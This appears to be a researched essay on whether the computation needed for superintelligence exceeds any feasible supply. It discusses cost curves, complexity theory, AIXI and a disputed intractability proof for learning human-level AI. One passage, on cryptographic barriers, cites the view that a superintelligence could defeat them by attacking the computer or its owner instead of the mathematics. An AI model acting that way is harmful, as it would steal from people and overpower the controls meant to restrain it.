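# Does the computing cost of superintelligence outrun any feasible supply?

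## What the claim says and how to test it

Artificial superintelligence is a hypothetical AI system that far exceeds the best humans in nearly all intellectual work. Many of the largest AI organisations aim to build its forerunner, artificial general intelligence (AGI), within about a decade. AGI would roughly match people across the range of mental tasks.

Some critics think superintelligence will never arrive because the computation it needs grows faster than any supply of chips, energy, data and money can. The machine-learning researcher Dettmers (2025), in *Why AGI Will Not Happen*, argues from "the physical reality of computation" that even AGI will stay out of reach. The worry is more than fifty years old.

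### Computation, training and loss

Engineers count AI computation in FLOP, or floating-point operations. One FLOP is a single addition or multiplication of two decimal numbers, and FLOP/s is the number performed per second. A chip that performs 10^15 FLOP/s needs about 300 years to perform 10^25 FLOP. Ten thousand such chips, running continuously at full speed, need about twelve days.

A developer needs computation both to train a model and to run it, and a shortage could limit either. Training compute is used to build the model. The computer repeatedly runs examples through the model, measures how wrong its predictions are and adjusts the numbers inside it. Inference compute is used to produce each answer or action afterwards, and a model that works through many attempts before it answers can use a lot of it.

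A model's loss measures how wrong its predictions are. *The Mathematics of AI Winters* (Noguer i Alonso and Pacheco Aznar, 2026) gives the textbook form, L(h) = E[ℓ(h(x), y)], where ℓ is a penalty for predicting h(x) when the truth is y, and E is the average over all the cases that might come up. For a language model, the penalty is usually the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the word that came next. This is about 0.69 for a probability of one in two and about 4.6 for one in a hundred. Some of the loss is irreducible, because no amount of training reveals which of two equally good words a writer picked. Loss is easy to measure, but it is an average error and does not measure intelligence.

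### The claim in three premises

C(q) is the computation needed to reach capability level q, and S(t) is the computation that people can supply by year t. The strongest form of the claim, which requires three premises, is that superintelligence begins at a level q where C(q) exceeds S(t) for every year t, however hard people try.

1. Steepness: each further step in capability costs many times more than the step before.
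2. Supply: chips, energy, data and money grow too slowly, or stop growing too soon, to follow the cost curve upward.
3. Distance: superintelligence lies beyond the point where cost and supply part.

Critics usually argue that difficulty rises steeply with intelligence and leave the rest of the claim implicit. The technology writer Ramez Naam, quoted in Gwern's *Complexity no Bar to AI*, held that a mind of intelligence 2 is probably more than twice as hard to create as one of intelligence 1. He thought the difficulty might rise with the square or cube of the level, or exponentially. Gwern objects that Naam's calculations hold resources fixed. The objection is fair, because steeply rising difficulty need not stop progress if resources also grow steeply.

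The supply premise also needs a date and a definition of "feasible." Feasible supply could mean what physics allows from all the matter and energy within reach, or what the economy of the coming decades could pay for, which is far less. A limit on one technology also need not apply to the next. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord distinguishes the limits of intelligence itself, of the resources in a solar system, of silicon chips, of neural networks and of the available training data. He points out that the best possible silicon chip may fall far short of what physics permits per unit of resource.

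Whether the distance premise holds depends on what counts as superintelligence. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good described a machine that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) sets a higher bar, a system more capable than large organisations of people. Both definitions require a wide margin over human ability across many fields. A chess program that beats every grandmaster is too narrow to qualify, and an AGI at the level of a good professional in every field would be broad enough but without much margin. Requiring more breadth or a wider margin increases the computing needed.

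Breadth may also introduce obstacles that more computation cannot overcome. Ord notes that much recent progress came from training on problems whose answers a program can check, and that performance may level off where no such check exists, even with unlimited computation. If so, the critics could be right that superintelligence will not come but wrong that computing cost is the reason.

### From Lighthill to Walsh

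In 1972 Britain's Science Research Council, unsure how much AI research to fund, asked the Cambridge mathematician Sir James Lighthill for an outsider's survey. In the *Lighthill Report* (1973), he found disappointment in every part of the field and singled out one general cause, which he called the combinatorial explosion. When a program reasons by trying out combinations of the facts it holds, the number of combinations grows explosively as facts are added. In automatic theorem proving, he wrote, the explosion was "rapidly cancelling out any advantages from increase in computer power". His claim therefore concerns both how steeply the required computation grows and how much computing power is available.

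Chess is the standard example. A player has about 35 legal moves at each turn, and a game lasts about 80 turns, counting both players' turns. Noguer i Alonso and Pacheco Aznar calculate that the full tree of games has 35^80, or roughly 10^123, positions. A pruning method that skips branches which cannot affect the result reduces this to about 10^61 in the best case, which is still more than any computer could search.

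Computers nevertheless play chess far better than people do. They search a tiny part of the tree and use rules of thumb, or heuristics, to judge the positions where they stop. The figure of 10^123 describes the computation needed for perfect play by exhaustive search, and beating the world champion took only a tiny fraction of that.

Lighthill thought heuristics were the only thing that worked, but he counted them as a setback because the knowledge in them came from people. Later chess programs acquired such knowledge by playing against themselves. He also described handwriting recognition as "completely out of reach", and he blamed the combinatorial explosion for the failure of machines to learn spoken vocabularies much larger than the ten digits. Ordinary phones now do both. The explosion was real for the methods of 1972, but he mistook the growth in computation those methods needed for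 growth that any method would need.

The computer scientist Toby Walsh gave the worry its modern wording in *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016), where he remarks, as one of several arguments, that exponential growth in performance is not enough to run super-exponential algorithms. He was arguing against the "singularity", a runaway in which machines redesign themselves and their intelligence grows exponentially. He still expected superhuman AI within 30 or 40 years, so using his remark to show that superintelligence is infeasible goes well beyond what he claimed.

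### Three kinds of growth

Polynomial growth scales as n raised to a fixed power, such as n^3. Exponential growth scales as a fixed number raised to the power n, such as 2^n. Super-exponential growth, such as n factorial (n! = 1 × 2 × 3 × … × n), eventually overtakes every exponential.

| n | n^3 (polynomial) | 2^n (exponential) | n! (super-exponential) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 125 | 32 | 120 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 1,024 | 3,628,800 |
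| 20 | 8,000 | about 1 million | 2.4 × 10^18 |
| 50 | 125,000 | 1.1 × 10^15 | 3.0 × 10^64 |
| 100 | 1,000,000 | 1.3 × 10^30 | 9.3 × 10^157 |

At n = 5 the polynomial is the largest of the three. The labels describe what happens once n is large enough, which may be well beyond the range anyone cares about.

The word "exponential" also describes two different relationships in this debate. The supply of computation grows exponentially over time, while the computation needed may grow exponentially with capability. If both hold, capability rises at a constant rate, so progress neither accelerates nor stops. In the range that Genewein and colleagues describe, progress would be slow at one end, where each equal step in capability requires multiplying computation by a constant factor, and exponential at the other, where capability rises in proportion to computation.

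### Ten years of supply

Suppose supply starts at 10^25 FLOP and grows fivefold a year. The starting point is a round number, not an estimate of today's largest training run. The growth rate is a little above the fourfold a year that Genewein and colleagues give for such runs over the past decade. In ten years, supply grows by a factor of 5^10, or about 10^7, to about 10^32 FLOP. Solving C(q) = S for q gives the capability this supply allows.

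| Cost curve C(q) | q at 10^25 FLOP | q at 10^32 FLOP | Change in q | Years until q doubles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| q^5 | 100,000 | 2,500,000 | 25-fold | 2.2 |
| 10^q | 25 | 32 | up 28% | 36 |
| 10^(q^2) | 5 | 5.7 | up 13% | 107 |

Critics have the last row in mind. Ten million times more computation moves the system from 5 to about 5.7, and reaching 10 would take 10^100 FLOP.

However, the table doesn't show whether superintelligence is feasible, because it doesn't specify how far above the starting level superintelligence lies. If the target is 10% above the starting level, fivefold growth reaches it within four months on the polynomial curve, in under four years on the exponential curve and in seven and a half years on the super-exponential curve. If the target is a thousand times the starting level, reaching it takes more than twenty-one years even on the polynomial curve, the mildest.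 Because a near target on the steepest curve can be reached sooner than a far one on the mildest, proof that the curve is steep doesn't help the critics unless someone also shows how far away the target is.

The example also assumes a particular shape for the growth of supply. Ord works through models in which AI speeds up its own development and capability grows doubly exponentially, meaning that its logarithm grows exponentially. If supply grew that way, q would rise exponentially even on the curve 10^(q^2). Whether such growth could last is an empirical question, which Walsh's remark doesn't settle because it concerns only exponential growth.

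### The choice of scale

A larger difficulty, not visible in the table, is that the unit of q is still undefined. Walsh himself raises the point as a "quibble", noting that exponential growth in intelligence becomes linear when intelligence is measured on a logarithmic scale.

The same move works on cost curves. Take the systems in the first row and relabel each one by the logarithm of its old level, so that s = log q. The machines and their costs stay the same, but the curve q^5 becomes 10^(5s), which is exponential. A 25-fold improvement in q becomes a rise in s from 5 to 6.4, or 28%. All three rows of the table could describe the same series of machines, with levels measured on three different scales. Calling the cost of intelligence "super-exponential" is therefore meaningless until someone chooses a scale and gives a reason for it.

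This also happens with real measures of skill. Chess programs have gained points on the Elo rating scale at a roughly steady rate. Ord points out that Elo is the logarithm of a more basic quantity, a player's strength, and that the ratio of two players' strengths gives the odds that one beats the other. Measured by those odds against a fixed opponent, the same programs have improved exponentially. He also notes that the average time a system works before making a mistake could become infinite on the day its share of correct answers reaches 100%, even though 100% is an ordinary, finite number.

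The choice of scale can even settle the answer by definition. In *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026), Mikhail Burtsev of the London Institute for Mathematical Sciences defines capability as the average logarithm of how much cheaper a fixed set of tasks has become at a fixed standard. Equal steps on that scale are therefore equal multiples of cost by construction. He calls it a local coordinate, not a universal measure of intelligence. He puts AGI at 0.5 and superintelligence at 0.8 on a scale where 1 is the limit of the current research paradigm, and says these values are illustrative. That is enough for his purpose, which is to study how feedback behaves, but it provides no evidence on the distance premise.

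A small gain in the chosen units may be a large one in practice. In Gwern's reconstruction of the sceptical argument, a better agent solves only slightly larger problems, earns only slightly greater rewards and so changes little in the long run. He doubts each step. We can't tell from the number alone whether the move from 5 to 5.7 in the table is trivial or is the gap between a competent mathematician and one who outdoes the whole profession.

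Relabelling the levels doesn't change how much computation is needed to build and run a system described by what it can do, such as "a system that outperforms the best specialists in nearly every field". If that system needs 10^30 FLOP, the supply in the example is enough after seven years. If it needs 10^60, the wait is fifty years, assuming fivefold growth could last that long.

That computing cost is for the best method known at the time, and methods improve. Getting the same capability from less computation is usually called algorithmic progress. Genewein and colleagues estimate that it reduces the computation needed for training about threefold a year, with considerable uncertainty. If that rate also held, the fifty years would shrink to thirty.

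## Complexity theory on hard problems

Better methods reduce the computation needed for a given capability, but nobody knows in advance how far it can fall. Complexity theory, the branch of computer science that studies how the work of solving a problem grows with the problem's size, gives a partial answer. Some of its results hold for every possible method, including methods nobody has invented yet.

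Some critics use those results to argue against superintelligence. They say that intelligence consists in solving problems, that most problems worth solving are hard in the theorists' sense, and that a hard problem stays hard however clever the solver is. Machines would then face the same limits as people and get only slightly further. Nathan Myhrvold, formerly Microsoft's chief technology officer, applied the argument to mathematics in a passage that Gwern quotes. Myhrvold wrote that because some mathematical problems will always be beyond computers, people who work at that boundary "need never fear for lack of work".

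### Four kinds of hard problem

In complexity theory, a "problem" is an infinite family of puzzles, and each puzzle is an "instance". For example, finding the shortest round trip through any list of towns is a problem, and finding it for twelve particular towns is an instance. A problem belongs to the class P if some method solves every instance in a number of steps that is polynomial in the instance's size, n. A problem is intractable if it can be solved in principle, but not by any polynomial-time method.

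The class NP contains the yes-or-no problems for which a computer can check the evidence for a "yes" in polynomial time. Anyone can add up the distances on a proposed tour and see whether it is shorter than 1,000 kilometres, although finding such a tour may be very difficult. An NP-hard problem is at least as hard as everything in NP. *P ?= NP* (Aaronson, 2017) surveys the field's central open question, which is whether P and NP are the same class, so that every answer that is quick to check is also quick to find. Most specialists think the classes differ, but nobody has proved it. If they do differ, every NP-hard problem is intractable.

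Some classes are harder than NP. PSPACE covers the problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes, and EXPTIME covers those it can solve in exponential time. A problem is "complete" for a class if it belongs to the class and is as hard as anything in it.

| Class | Example | Could one method be fast on every instance? |
|---|---|---|
| NP-hard | Finding the shortest round trip through n cities | Probably not, but no proof exists |
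| PSPACE-complete | Planning a sequence of actions that leads from a starting situation to a goal | Probably not, but no proof exists |
| EXPTIME-complete | Deciding who wins from a given chess position on an n × n board | No, and a proof exists |
| Undecidable | Deciding whether an arbitrary computer program ever stops | No method of any speed works on every instance, and a proof exists |

The proof that generalised chess is intractable applies to boards that grow without limit. The ordinary board has 64 squares and a finite number of positions, so a theorem about how computing time grows with board size doesn't limit how well anyone can play on it. IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov on the ordinary board in 1997, more than a decade after the proof.

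### Problems that no machine can solve

Walsh argues against a runaway in machine intelligence partly on the grounds that no computer, however fast, can decide an undecidable problem. He also expects complexity to limit AI's performance on many other problems. He concedes that much of complexity theory concerns the worst case, while much of AI consists of heuristics that work in practice on problems that are intractable in the worst case. But he says heuristics have limits too, and that even a superhuman intelligence that settles for approximate answers will fail on some classes of problems.

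Theorists have proved limits of this kind, assuming that P and NP differ. One such limit concerns long lists of conditions, each of the form "at least one of these three switches is in the stated position". Only one of the eight ways to set three switches breaks a condition, so setting every switch by coin flip satisfies seven eighths of the conditions on average. Even among lists that can be fully satisfied, no polynomial-time method can guarantee to beat seven eighths by any fixed margin on every list. This limit on the worst lists applies to a superintelligence working in polynomial time just as it does to a person.

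Yampolskiy (2017), in *The Singularity May Be Near*, answers Walsh point by point. He agrees that undecidable problems will stay undecidable, but argues that a system needn't solve them to qualify as superintelligent, and that plenty of solvable problems remain at every level of difficulty. That seems right, since no human can decide for every program whether it stops. He also suggests, less convincingly, that machines could avoid most complexity limits by switching to quantum computers or to kinds of computation not yet discovered. Aaronson reports a widely studied conjecture that some NP problems are hard for quantum computers too.

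According to a more radical argument, the human mind itself belongs among the unsolvable problems. On this view, a mind is a system that keeps changing as it interacts with its surroundings, which gives it more power than an ordinary computer program. The upper bound for human-level intelligence would then lie in Σ₂, a class at the second level of a hierarchy that logicians use to rank unsolvable problems. Σ₂ contains problems whose difficulty grows faster than any computable function, so even exponential growth in computing power would never reach superintelligence.

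An upper bound on human intelligence doesn't establish what people can do, because Σ₂ also contains every easier problem, down to adding two numbers. To get from the bound to the conclusion, someone would have to show that people actually solve the problems that outgrow every computable function, and that a superintelligence would have to solve them too.

### The price of a perfect agent

The computing cost of one idealised kind of general intelligence has an exact formula. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter devised an agent called AIXI, which pursues reward in a world it doesn't know. At each step it considers every computable world that fits its observations so far. It gives each world a weight that halves with every extra bit in the program that describes it, so simpler worlds count for more. Then it takes the action with the highest expected total reward. No computer can run AIXI exactly,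 because that would require knowing which of infinitely many programs ever produce an output, which is the undecidable problem in the table.

*Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* describes AIXItl, a computable version of AIXI. It considers only programs that are at most l bits long and take at most t steps per move. Before its first move, AIXItl checks every string of up to m bits for a proof that a program never overestimates its own future reward, and keeps the programs with such a proof. On each move, it runs all of these programs and takes the action proposed by the one with the highest estimate. There are about 2^l programs of up to l bits, so each move takes on the order of t × 2^l steps. The preparation takes about m² × 2^m steps, which is usually far more.

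These are impossible sums. A program of 1,000 bits, about as long as 125 characters of text, already makes 2^l roughly 10^301.

AIXItl does at least as well, by its own reward estimates, as any program within the length limit l and time limit t that has a short enough proof. Running the best of those programs alone would take at most time t. The factor of 2^l arises because the best program isn't known in advance, so AIXItl tries them all. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* notes that if a program that outperforms people exists, AIXItl will match it, up to an "unfortunately very large" constant factor. The formula therefore describes the computation used by one very wasteful method with a very strong guarantee, and it doesn't follow that other methods need as much.

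The human genome has about three billion letters, each with four possible values, which allows about 10^(1.8 billion) genomes of that length. Evolution produced the human brain after trying a vanishingly small fraction of them. *10 quick takes about AGI*, a post on an online forum, treats evolution's search as an upper limit on how hard it can be to find algorithms for general reasoning. A commenter there objects that evolution had an unimaginably large amount of physical "computation", so the limit may be too loose to be useful. Either way, the search can take far fewer than 2^l steps. Training on human data is another way to search, although there is a claimed proof that this is also intractable.

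*Can Intelligence Explode?* (Hutter, 2012) uses a measure of intelligence that runs from 0 to 1 and averages an agent's performance over all computable environments, with more weight on the simpler ones. AIXI has the highest possible score, so intelligence on this measure has an upper bound. Hutter illustrates this with a world that contains only games of noughts and crosses, where perfect play is easy to learn. Once an agent has learned it, no amount of extra computation can make it more intelligent.

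Whether the ceiling matters depends on how far below it people are. Hutter doubts that people are already close to optimal at achieving their goals and finds no good argument that they are, though he says he can't rule it out. Walsh agrees that there is no reason to place the limit at the human level, but sees equally little reason to place it far above. The mathematics of AIXI doesn't settle this, because nobody can compute a person's score on the scale.

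### From hard classes to small advantages

Gwern reconstructs the sceptical argument as follows. Most tasks that an intelligent agent needs to solve belong to hard complexity classes, and agents can solve only small instances of them. Improving an AI would therefore let it solve only slightly larger problems, for slightly greater rewards. The argument concludes that little would change in the long run for any one AI, and therefore for all AIs together.

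The argument starts from complexity classes, which describe a problem's worst instances. Programs routinely solve large instances of NP-hard problems that arise in practice. Researchers have found the provably shortest tour for a traveling salesman problem with 85,900 cities. A planning program that Gwern cites solved a satellite-scheduling benchmark with 989,250 possible actions by translating it into a logical formula with about 20 million variables and 70 million clauses. After the translation, the program found a plan in 14.5 seconds and never had to undo a choice.

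Much larger problems can be solved if a near-optimal answer is acceptable. By 2007 researchers had found a tour of 1,904,711 cities around the world that was within 0.0474% of the shortest possible length. The number of possible tours for that many cities has about 11 million digits. It helped that on the Earth's surface, going from one city to another by way of a third is never shorter than going directly, which rules out the hardest cases. With arbitrary distances, no fast method could guarantee a tour within any fixed percentage of the shortest, unless P = NP.

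A proof about "every possible method" may apply only to methods of a certain kind, as sorting shows. A list of n items can start in any of n! orders, and one comparison between two items at best halves the number of orders still possible. Any method that sorts only by comparing items therefore needs at least log₂(n!) comparisons in the worst case, which is about 18.5 million for a million items. But if the items are whole numbers between 0 and 100, a program can put each one directly into a numbered slot and finish after about a million steps. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the program doesn't compare items.

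Engineers can sometimes change the task. A warehouse robot doesn't need a forklift driver's eyesight if the floor has barcodes, and a self-driving car can use laser sensors that would distract a human driver.

Complexity classes are still useful. The theory correctly predicts that an AI designed to reason by exact probability calculations over thousands of interacting facts will fail. This gives designers reason to avoid particular methods, but it is much weaker evidence that the underlying task is out of reach.

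If a task really is hard and no such escape exists, though, the advantage of a faster machine depends on how quickly the required computation grows with problem size. When the growth is steeply exponential, even a much faster machine can solve only slightly larger problems, so the sceptics are right in this case. Gwern replies that specialised chips and careful programming can bring gains of several orders of magnitude, enough to double the size of a solvable problem or multiply it by ten. That holds when the growth is polynomial, or exponential with a base close to 1. Aaronson gives the example of 1.0000001^n, which is only about 1.1 when n is a million. He adds that such mild cases are rare in practice and that most of the hard problems people care about have a noticeably larger base.

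A better method can reduce computing time more than a faster machine can. A round trip through 20 cities has about 6 × 10^16 possible routes. A method published in 1962 stores the best path through each smaller group of cities and builds the answer from those paths, which takes only about 4 × 10^8 steps. Much of the progress in route-finding came from people who thought of better methods, and a superintelligence would presumably think of more. This history suggests that Yampolskiy was wrong to write that, on problems with only approximate solutions, improvements would come from additional hardware and not from higher intelligence.

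P ≠ NP would restrict all ordinary digital computation and, Aaronson says, might plausibly apply to human brains too, so we can't infer from it whether machines or people will do better. In his example, robots trying to defeat humanity would only need "imperfect heuristics better than the imperfect heuristics" that people have from evolution, not a fast way to solve arbitrary NP problems.

Wherever there is competition, a slight advantage can bring a large reward. Gwern compares the 2016 version of the chess program Komodo with Magnus Carlsen at his peak. Their ratings of 3358 and 2882 give Komodo an expected score of 94% in a single game. If Komodo has a 94% chance of winning each game independently, it wins a five-game match about 99.8% of the time. Shipping companies have profit margins of a few percent, so a company that cuts its costs by 1% or 2% through better routes has a large advantage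 over its rivals. The sceptics' claim that a slight advantage brings only a slight reward is stronger where nobody is competing, because a forecast that is 1% more accurate may be worth only about 1% more.

Small advantages also compound. A scientific result depends on a series of steps, such as choosing a question, designing the experiment and reading the data correctly. If the gains at each step multiply, someone who is 10% better at each of ten steps is 2.6 times as productive. A successful program can also run in many places at once, because duplicating it takes only a copy command and another computer. A world-class Go player, by comparison, takes fifteen years or more to train and comes from a pool of millions of children.

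Gwern's best evidence that diminishing returns needn't matter comes from animals. A house mouse has about 71 million neurons, a cat about 760 million and a human about 86 billion. The cat has nearly eleven times as many neurons as the mouse but is clearly not eleven times as clever. Each extra neuron seems to have added less than the one before, yet humans remade the planet. The comparison is rough, because brains differ in much more than neuron count, and we can't infer from it what the next thousandfold increase would bring. But it does show that steeply diminishing returns once left room for a very large practical difference.

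Gwern holds that any one of his objections, if true, defeats the complexity argument. That is logically fair, because an argument fails if any step it depends on is false. But superintelligence could still be too expensive for some reason unrelated to complexity classes.

### Go and protein structure

We can compare the sceptical argument with what happened in Go and protein structure prediction. Theorists had shown that both were hard in a general form before machines became good at them.

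Deciding who wins from a given Go position on an n × n board is at least as hard as every problem in PSPACE. Yet in March 2016 DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, by four games to one. AlphaGo had not solved Go, but it and its successors judged positions and moves better than people do. By 2018, according to Gwern, teams of a human and a program no longer played better than the program alone. Myhrvold argued that hard problems would keep people in work, but in the same passage he named chess and Go as games at which machines had already reached superhuman level. Gwern points out that these games are hard in the same way that was supposed to protect mathematicians.

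Proteins are chains of small molecules that fold into complicated shapes, and the shape largely determines what a protein does. Ramez Naam cited some important cases of protein folding as examples of exponentially hard problems. Finding the shape with the lowest energy is NP-hard even in simplified models where the chain lies on a grid. In 2020 DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicted many structures about as accurately as laboratory experiments can measure them, which no expert could do by judgement alone. DeepMind later released predictions for about 200 million proteins.

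The hardness results were correct, but they applied to arbitrary chains. Most natural proteins fold by themselves, often in less than a second, and a protein that took a billion years to fold would have been useless to the organism that made it. Natural proteins are thus a selection of easy cases, and AlphaFold 2 learned their regularities from structures that experimenters had already determined. Its success doesn't carry over to every conceivable chain, and simulating the underlying physics exactly still takes far too much computation for anything but very small systems.

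### What may stay out of reach

In both examples the machine could exploit typical cases and approximate answers. Cryptographers design their problems so that neither helps. They use problems they believe are hard in typical cases as well as the worst ones, and they choose keys at random. A key that is 99% correct usually decrypts nothing. Trying every 256-bit key takes up to about 10^77 attempts, and a millionfold increase in speed helps only as much as shortening the key by about 20 bits. NP-hardness alone wouldn't give this protection, because it concerns only the worst case. A large quantum computer could break ciphers that depend on the difficulty of factoring large numbers. But a well-designed cipher may be secure against any mind, provided that the conjectures behind it are true.

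Aaronson also argues that the success of heuristics gives a biased picture, because people don't attempt searches they know to be hopeless. His examples are searching all formal proofs of up to a billion lines for one of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, and searching for a 10-megabyte program that reproduces most of Wikipedia. Both searches would be practical if P equalled NP and the algorithm for solving NP problems were fast. Without such an algorithm, a superintelligence might find the proof by insight, but it couldn't count on finding it by search.

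In exact optimisation, improving a solution by the last fraction of a percent can take more computation than all the earlier work. For many large problems, even a superintelligence would therefore have to accept a very good answer without proof that it is the best.

Imprecise measurement also limits prediction in chaotic systems such as the weather. If the error in a forecast doubles every day, measuring the starting conditions a thousand times more precisely extends the useful forecast by only about ten days, and better reasoning can't supply the missing precision. Controlling a system instead of predicting it can sometimes get around this limit too. Gwern recalls a remark attributed to the mathematician John von Neumann, that we shall predict the stable processes and control the unstable ones. A mind that can't forecast a crowd's behaviour a month ahead might still influence it day by day.

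Keith Adams, who helped start Facebook's AI laboratory in 2013, wants to base the whole debate on limits like these. In *"Intelligence" is not a technical term. Hardness is*, an essay published by the investment firm Pebblebed, he complains that nobody can prove theorems about "intelligence" because the word has no fixed technical meaning, whereas "hardness" has one that applies to every solver. He wants people who fear superintelligence to build barriers out of hard problems, as cryptographers do, and he expects natural hard problems to limit machines even if nobody builds such barriers.

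Adams is right that arguments about a mind with unlimited powers leave out real constraints, but he overstates the contrast between "intelligence" and "hardness". Hutter's measure is a formal definition of intelligence, and there are theorems about it, although it is useless as a practical test because nobody can compute it. "Hardness" describes problems, so it doesn't measure how much better one solver is than another, which is the point in dispute about superintelligence.

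His barriers would also have to be impossible to get round. *10 quick takes about AGI* says that some ciphers may defeat even a superintelligence, but that this probably wouldn't restrain it much, since it could go after the computer or its owner. Intelligence agencies already work this way. Gwern describes how the US National Security Agency, according to documents leaked by Edward Snowden, intercepted computers in the post to plant hardware in them and obtained keys by theft or legal order, so it did not have to solve the mathematics. Natural barriers are even less reliable. A cryptographer deliberately chooses a hard instance of a problem, but nobody does this in medicine, engineering or business. In those fields, a machine could outdo the best human expert without finding the optimal answer.

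## The claimed proof that learning human-level intelligence is intractable

Even if hard problems don't prevent machines from outdoing people, finding the program for such a machine could itself be a hard problem. Developers usually search for programs by machine learning, training them on examples, many of which come from what people write and do. *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, 2024) claims to prove that this search is intractable when the goal is a human-like or human-level mind.

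The paper assumes that the mind is a kind of computation, but argues that something can be possible in principle and still take far too long to build.

If the proof is correct, superintelligence is also out of reach by the same route. A superintelligence could presumably guess how people respond to a situation too, so anyone who trained one quickly on human examples would have done what the proof rules out.

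### Dr Ingenia's task

The argument begins with a fictional engineer, Dr Ingenia, who works under better conditions than any real engineer. Ingenia can draw examples of human behaviour at will, each pairing a situation with something a person might do in it. The examples contain no errors, irrelevant detail or sampling bias. Ingenia can use any learning method, including ones nobody has invented yet. Ingenia also knows that a suitable program exists, because human cognition is assumed to be a computation.

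Van Rooij and colleagues call the task AI-by-Learning. They write each situation s as a string of n bits and each behaviour as a string of m bits. B is the set of all possible behaviours, and B_s is the smaller set that people might show in situation s. A program that picks a behaviour at random has probability |B_s|/|B| of picking one in B_s, which is the chance level. If behaviours are ten bits long, B contains 1,024 of them, and if people might show 32 of those in a given situation, the chance level is about 3%.

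Ingenia receives a number K and a way of sampling from a distribution D, which determines how often each pair of situation and behaviour turns up. The task is to find a program A of at most K bits that satisfies

Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s|/|B| + ε(n).

The search only has to succeed with probability δ(n). Both δ(n) and ε(n) may be very small, as long as they are "non-negligible", meaning at least 1/n^d for some fixed power d once n is large. For n = 1,000 and d = 2, this minimum is one in a million, so Ingenia passes with a method that succeeds only one time in a million and, when it does, beats blind guessing by one part in a million.

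K is the memory available for the program. The candidate programs must include something at least as rich as simple neural networks or logic circuits. All of them may be fast to run, in which case any difficulty comes from finding the program rather than running it.

### From a fast learner to a hard problem

The proof connects AI-by-Learning to an artificial puzzle called Perfect-vs-Chance, which has nothing to do with human minds. The solver can sample pairs (x, y), where x is a string of n bits and y is a single bit. The solver also gets a number k and a promise that one of two cases holds:

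- Perfect: some efficient program of at most k bits predicts y from x every time.
- Chance: no program of at most k bits, however slow, predicts y with a probability above 1/2 + 1/2^(n^(1−c)), where c is a fixed number between 0 and 1.

With c = 1/2 and n = 10,000, no program in the second case can beat a coin flip by more than 1/2^100, or about 10^-30.

The solver has to say whether there is a perfect rule or no usable rule at all. This is hard because the samples can look like coin flips in both cases, and the obvious way to detect a hidden rule is to search for it among about 2^k programs. Van Rooij and colleagues rely on a 2022 result by the theorist Shuichi Hirahara, which implies that Perfect-vs-Chance is intractable if no fast method, even one that makes random choices, can solve NP-hard problems.

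Now suppose somebody invents a method M that solves AI-by-Learning in polynomial time. Anyone could then solve Perfect-vs-Chance as follows:

1. Treat each x as a situation and each y as a behaviour, set K = k, and run M on the samples.
2. Test the program that M returns on fresh samples and count its correct predictions.
3. Repeat both steps many times and keep the program with the best score.
4. Answer "perfect" if that program clearly beats a coin flip, and "chance" if it doesn't.

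In the perfect case a good program exists, so each run of M has a probability of at least δ(n) of finding one that beats a coin flip by ε(n). In the chance case no program of at most k bits beats a coin flip by that much, so M can't return one. The best score among the runs therefore shows which case holds.

Repeating the runs and testing the results adds little work. Suppose M succeeds in one run out of 100 and then predicts correctly 51% of the time. In 500 runs, it has a more than 99% chance of succeeding at least once, and 200,000 fresh samples per run are enough to reliably tell 51% accuracy from 50%. That makes 100 million tests, which a computer can handle easily. Since δ(n) and ε(n) shrink no faster than a power of n, the number of runs and tests grows only polynomially in n.

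A fast M would therefore quickly solve a problem that supposedly has no fast solution, so no fast M exists. Van Rooij and colleagues call this the Ingenia Theorem.

### What the authors infer

Every AI system that people build comes from either a fast procedure or a slow one stopped early. Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that all such systems fail to meet even Ingenia's very low standard. They call them "decoys", which look human in loose tests but go wrong in exponentially many situations. They add that engineers can't avoid this problem by modelling language, reasoning and perception separately, because a fast way to build the parts and join them would be a fast way to build the whole.

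They also argue that nobody can call human-level AI inevitable without a fast procedure that provably finds it. This argument counts against anyone who claims certainty, but it doesn't affect a forecaster who merely expects success, since engineers often build things without first proving they will work.

In June 2026, two of the original authors restated the claim more vividly in a psychology journal. Van Rooij and Guest (2026), in *Combining Psychology With Artificial Intelligence*, write that the sun will die out before anyone creates AGI through machine learning. In *Psychologists shouldn't replace thinking with AI*, a Radboud University press release about the article, van Rooij says that companies won't even get close with "astronomical levels of resources".

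The theorem can't support a comparison with the life of the sun, because it doesn't give the number of steps learning would take. A computer that performs 10^20 steps a second would complete about 10^37 steps in the sun's remaining five billion years or so. If learning to handle situations of n bits took 2^n steps, 124 bits would already be too many, but if it took 2^(n/1000) steps, the same computer could manage more than 120,000 bits. Both formulas are exponential, and the theorem doesn't show which of them, if either, is closer to the truth.

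Van Rooij and colleagues cite studies in which AI systems seemed human-like until researchers tested them more rigorously. Those failures are real, but Ingenia's task requires only that a system do far better than chance, which it can do while differing from people in many ways. Language models already predict the next word of human text far more often than blind guessing among tens of thousands of words would, even when the preceding text runs to thousands of words. To defend applying the theorem to real systems, one would have to argue that n is still small in these cases and that the advantage will vanish as n grows.

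The paper also says that anyone who finds an AI very human-like is "not testing it critically enough". Unless critics specify in advance which tests would count, no result could be evidence against that claim.

### Any data or human data

The most serious objection is that the distribution D stands for human behaviour in the thought experiment, but in the proof it can be any distribution that a computer can sample in polynomial time. Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, identifies this switch as the central flaw.

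The switch happens in the first step of the reduction, which runs M on samples from Perfect-vs-Chance and works only if M learns from them. But a method that learns well from human behaviour may learn nothing from those samples, in which case it doesn't solve Perfect-vs-Chance and there is no contradiction. The proof works only if M must succeed on every distribution, and Guerzhoy notes that the paper's appendix does require M to learn "regardless of the distribution".

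Read literally, the theorem rules out a fast method that learns everything learnable by a short, efficient program. Guerzhoy points out that theorists have known roughly this since the 1980s. This differs from claiming that human behaviour is too hard to learn. He compares confusing the two claims to calling a particular logic puzzle intractable because the general class of such puzzles is NP-hard.

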